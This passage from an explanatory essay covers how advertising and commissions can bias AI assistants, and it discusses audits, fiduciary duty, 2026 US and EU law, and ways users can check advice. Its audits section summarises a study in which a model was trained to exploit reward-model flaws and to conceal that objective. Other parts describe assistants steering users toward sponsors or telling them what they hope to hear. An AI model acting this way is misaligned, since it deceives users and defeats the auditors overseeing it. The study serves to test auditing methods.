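The example assumes that full advertising destroys 90 percent of the service's usefulness, which is extreme. In other cases that Ji and colleagues analyse, even a slight cap leaves users worse off. The model also assumes that the vendor is a monopolist, so no competitor can undercut its prices, and that users know how much advertising harms each plan. Users would then pay less for a plan that gave biased advice, which would discourage the vendor from offering one. Users who can't see the bias won't demand a lower price, so the case for a cap is probably stronger than it is in the model.

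### Keeping advertisements out of answers

Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, distinguish static advertisements from generative ones. A static advertisement is separate from the answer and the same for everyone who sees it. A generative advertisement is part of the answer, which the model writes after reading sponsored material along with the user's question. In the drug experiment, an advertisement in the prompt changed which drug the models chose. A vendor can rule this out by using only static advertisements and keeping them out of the model's input.

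An ad can be separate from the answer and still adapt to the conversation. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enabling Creative Enhancements*, OpenAI told advertisers that from 30 October 2026 it would by default adapt their ads to the conversation or the user's interests, sometimes by writing new headlines and descriptions in real time. Advertisers can opt out, but those who don't may never see every version that runs. This is compatible with OpenAI's promise to keep ads from influencing answers. But if the traveller has just told ChatGPT that she is anxious about missing a meeting, an airline's ad below the answer could be about punctuality.

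Past advertising can also bias an assistant. Wu and Bao point out that developers train models on people's reactions to earlier answers. If some of those answers contained sponsored text, a model could learn to favour the advertised product without any record that somebody paid for the promotion. The assistant might stay biased even after the vendor moved all its advertising out of the answers.

An outsider can test for some of this. One way is to track a hotel chain's share of recommendations before and after it starts to advertise, but this takes many answers. If the chain begins with 10 percent of recommendations, and the researcher collects n independent answers in each period, the standard error of the change is about

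√(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / n)

With 2,000 answers per period, this is just under one percentage point. She could detect a rise of two points but would probably miss a rise of half a point.

She could also compare accounts. Ji and colleagues report that when OpenAI launched its ads in February 2026, free users could turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. A researcher could ask the same questions on the same day from two free accounts, one with ads and one without. If both accounts used the same model and an advertiser's products came up more often in the account with ads, the ads would be affecting the answers. If the vendor had instead trained the model to favour advertisers, both accounts would show the same bias, and only the comparison over time could reveal it.

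A single suspicious answer proves little. Wu and Bao note that a model's output varies with chance and with the wording of the question, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce a violation. They want vendors to record which sources contributed to each part of an answer. An auditor could then see whether sponsored text had contributed to a recommendation, but would have to trust the vendor to keep the record honestly and couldn't tell from it what the model had learned in training.

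### Audits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find a divergent objective that had been deliberately trained into a language model. They trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and not to reveal this objective when asked. One invented flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

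Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used software that identifies which concepts are active inside the model. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers, as a member of the public can, and didn't find the objective.

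Four teams are too few to show that access explains the result, since the fourth may have failed because it was less skilled or less lucky. The training data also included documents describing the supposed flaws, an advantage the three successful teams might lack with a commercial product. If a travel assistant learned its preferences from ten years of commission-driven bookings, its training data would contain no such documents. Still, the result suggests that an outside auditor should ask for more access than the public gets, and that users can't expect to uncover a hidden objective by questioning an assistant.

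An audit for users' interests is easier in one respect, because the auditor of a travel assistant can start from a list of who pays the vendor. Marks and colleagues' teams had to discover the model's objective. With the contracts and the system prompt, the travel assistant's auditor could know within an hour which recommendations to suspect. She could then change which flights earn the vendor money and see whether the recommendations change, without looking inside the model.

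The main result should be how much worse off users are because of the payments. Wu and Bao suggest a standard of this kind:

U(answer with ads) ≥ α × U(answer without ads)

Here U measures how useful an answer is, and α (a different quantity from Ji and colleagues' advertising level) is the share of usefulness that must remain. Suppose the trip to Zurich is worth 300 euros to the traveller. The 140-euro flight leaves her with a benefit of 160 euros and the 210-euro flight with 90 euros, or 56 percent as much, so recommending the more expensive flight would fail a 90 percent standard. As with accuracy, the auditor has to score the conflict cases separately, because the average over all bookings could pass even if those cases fail.

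She also needs enough cases of each kind. If she finds no steering in n independent conflict cases, she can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Thirty clean cases would put it below 10 percent, and 300 below 1 percent. The traveller could accept a rate of 10 percent on flights, which is below her break-even point, but she should want a much lower rate for medicines or loans. The audit report also has to list the kinds of decision it covered.

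Auditors also have a conflict of interest when the vendor chooses and pays them. Lange wants reviewers who have no commercial tie to the developer, have access to the training data and the developer's own cost estimates, and have the authority to publish what they find. Most users could check whether an audit met these conditions, even though few could judge its methods.

### Fiduciary duty

Some writers would impose a legal or moral duty on vendors instead of relying on their incentives. Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* argues that companies that design an assistant to behave like a personal adviser should owe one to its users. The assistant would then have to disclose a conflict of interest, avoid it or decline to answer. For example, if a platform had taken money from payday lenders, its assistant would have to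 say so when a user asked about small-business loans.

Lange bases the duty on what the developer has undertaken to do. A developer that builds an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user invites her to rely on it. Lange thinks this can bind the developer even if its terms of service deny the duty. The undertaking is stronger when the assistant gives sensitive advice, encourages people to share personal information and is meant for long-term use. A general assistant that someone has used for months, and that stores her instructions and history, would normally qualify.

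He sets out four duties:

- *Loyalty* means acting in the user's interests and not subordinating them to the developer's own or anyone else's.
- *Care* means making competent, informed decisions, and finding out what the developer needs to know to make them.
- *Good faith* means changing the assistant only for purposes consistent with what users reasonably expect of it.
- *Candour* means telling users the facts they need to protect themselves, including when the assistant changes.

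Loyalty and care correspond roughly to benevolence and ability. If the travel vendor never checks its timetable data and the assistant sends the traveller to an airport with no flight, the vendor has failed in care, even though it gained nothing. A vendor that keeps excellent data but lets commissions affect the ranking has been disloyal, and on Lange's account this is true even when the commission flight is the best one. He compares the vendor to a trustee who invests a trust's money in a business from which she profits. She has breached her duty even if the business does well, because her own interest influenced the decision.

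Loyalty is therefore a demanding standard for vendors, but it doesn't reliably tell users whether to accept advice. The traveller loses nothing when an assistant that earns commission happens to recommend the best flight, so a breach of loyalty isn't by itself a reason to reject the advice. But she usually can't tell which recommendations the commission influenced, so she has reason to want the arrangement changed.

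Lange also distinguishes between the measurements that developers train on. Feedback that tracks whether the user benefited creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings measure benefit imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal when a developer knows that the ratings are misleading and doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Training for retention or revenue creates a conflict from the start.

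A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't affect its judgement, and if it can't do that either, it must stop the activity. The travel vendor could eliminate its conflict by refusing commissions. It could try to neutralise it by keeping the people who negotiate commissions away from the people who design the ranking, recording the reasons for each change and letting outsiders review them. A financial adviser can separate her commission from her advice, but Lange doubts that neutralising works well at present for assistants trained on engagement, because the measure that creates the conflict is also the target of the training.

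Critics object to the scope of these proposals. Lange's version covers long-term use of a hosted assistant, so it would not protect someone who asks a booking site's chatbot one question. He leaves open how it would apply to models that people run on their own computers. When one company builds the model and another deploys it, he assigns each duty to whoever controls the relevant decisions. That seems right for the travel assistant, where the booking site chose to favour the sponsors, but a court would have to work out which company controlled each decision.

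Critics also doubt that such duties are workable or affordable. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* replies that law firms and doctors' surgeries operate under them, and that AI companies have plenty of money. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a lawyer can refuse a client whose interests conflict with another's, while an assistant serves millions of people at once, some on opposite sides of the same dispute. In 2019, legal scholars Khan and Pozen raised a more basic doubt about treating online platforms as fiduciaries. As Lange summarises it, the companies' conflicts of interest are part of their structure, enforcement at that scale is difficult, and the fiduciary label might displace stronger measures. Lange responds by narrowing his proposal and offering it as an addition to regulation and competition policy.

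The remaining objection is that an assistant required to act in the user's best interests might be paternalistic, for example by refusing to help her choose a vape. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* answers that a fiduciary is an adviser and not a moral authority, so the assistant could warn her about the risks and still help, while refusing requests for something illegal or highly unethical. The paper admits that this line is hard to draw. But the problem arises mostly when someone has to decide what is good for the user, and much of loyalty doesn't require that. An assistant can recommend the vape that best fits her request without taking money from a manufacturer. Care raises a different problem, because a developer has to watch its users closely to notice harm that builds up over months. Lange acknowledges that this gives the developer more power over them.

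Until the law imposes such a duty, a vendor could accept one in a contract that users could enforce. That would be a better reason to rely on its assistant than a general promise to put users first.

### The law in late 2026

In the United States, the main protection already in force is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. If the travel vendor advertised that its assistant "finds the best flight for you" while some of its answers depended on commissions, the FTC would have a strong case. The case would be weaker if the vendor made no such promise and disclosed its commissions clearly.

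The FTC (2026) has used these rules against sellers of AI products. In August it finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay a total of $930,000. It had alleged that they falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered marketing service based on "active listening". The case concerned what companies said about a product, which is easier to prove than bias in a product's advice.

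The FTC has also proposed a policy statement on AI outputs and asked for public comments, as PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported in July. In the statement, the FTC warns that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The same reasoning would seem to apply to companies that steer answers for money, though the statement isn't about them.

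The FTC's latest investigations also do not appear to concern commercial steering. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports that the agency is examining risks to consumers from several AI companies and has not said whether it has found any violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the agency's demands for information to safety incidents.

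Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely. According to the Act's preamble, common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

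These bans probably wouldn't cover the Friday flight, because overpaying by 70 euros is unlikely to be a significant harm. They fit the payday loan experiment better. An assistant that steered people in financial trouble towards ruinous loans might well be exploiting their economic situation. A regulator would still have to show that the assistant did more than mention a lender.

In January 2026, US Senator Markey's office (2026) published letters about chatbot advertising to seven technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Markey asked each company whether it had made, or intended to make, any commercial agreement that would influence how its chatbot is trained or what it recommends. He asked all of them except OpenAI whether they had tested their chatbots for misleading or manipulative recommendations. These are the right questions for a user too, but companies don't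 have to answer a senator's letter.

Senator Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) describes it as banning advertising to minors through chatbots and limiting manipulative design. Biometric Update's *US lawmaker pushes AI safeguards for children and civil rights* adds that the FTC would have to prohibit features that encourage compulsive use, such as rewards for time spent and unprompted messages, when a company knows the user is a minor. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously on 5 August, but EPIC reports that the committee first weakened or removed some provisions, including individuals' right to sue. The bill had not become law when Markey's office announced the vote.

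The CHATBOT Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would prohibit targeted advertising to minors and restrict manipulative design, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Introduces Bills Targeting Kids’ AI Safety and Literacy* (2026). Neither bill's advertising ban would protect an adult like the traveller, though state laws might eventually do more. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and shows which ones restrict advertising or engagement-maximising design.

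### What a user can do now

A user can start by asking who gains if she accepts the answer. Someone often gains when the answer names a product, a company or a paid service. The vendor's pricing page may show whether it earns money from advertising or commissions, and an assistant that searches for her may be using tools whose operators earn money that way. She should also ask whether she has revealed which answer she hopes for, because an assistant trained for approval may give her that answer even if nobody is selling anything. How much she should check depends on how much harm a bad answer would do.

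| | Little at stake | A lot at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else gains from a particular answer | Follow the assistant | Follow it, but check any fact that would be costly to get wrong |
| Somebody gains | Follow it if checking costs more than it saves, and give it a rule such as "cheapest nonstop" | Use it to find options and facts, consult a source without the same interest, and make the final choice |

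People can easily misjudge whether checking is worth the effort, by underestimating the effort for small decisions and exaggerating it for large ones. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a commission has led the traveller to the wrong option. If the wrong flight costs 70 euros too much, her average loss is 17.50 euros, which may not justify an hour of searching. On a mortgage of 200,000 euros, an interest rate 0.3 percentage points too high costs about 600 euros in the first year, so at the same odds her average loss is 150 euros in that year alone.

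A second source helps much only if it doesn't share the first one's interest. Suppose one of two flights pays a commission, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The travel assistant steers users toward the commission in half the cases where it conflicts with their interest. If it recommends the commission flight, the chance that this flight is better rises only to about 63 percent. The traveler then asks a second assistant that has no stake, is right 90 percent of the time and makes its mistakes independently. If it agrees, the chance rises to 94 percent. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 16 percent. If the second assistant earned the same commission, its agreement would add little.

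The second source can have its own interest, as long as it differs from the assistant's. Two rival airlines will each favour their own flights on their websites, but she can compare the fares by checking both. For a loan or a medicine, she can ask an adviser who charges a fixed fee or has a legal duty to put her interests first. She should describe the problem to that adviser before mentioning what the assistant recommended, so that the recommendation doesn't influence the adviser's opinion.

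When the conflict of interest is serious and the stakes are high, a user should keep the final choice. In Dessein's model, handing over a decision can work better than discounting an adviser's recommendation, but only when the bias is modest and the user has a fair idea of its size. A borrower who doesn't know which lenders pay her assistant can't judge how biased it is. She can still ask it what the terms of each loan mean, what the total repayments would be and which questions to put to the lender, then check the figures against the contract before she signs.
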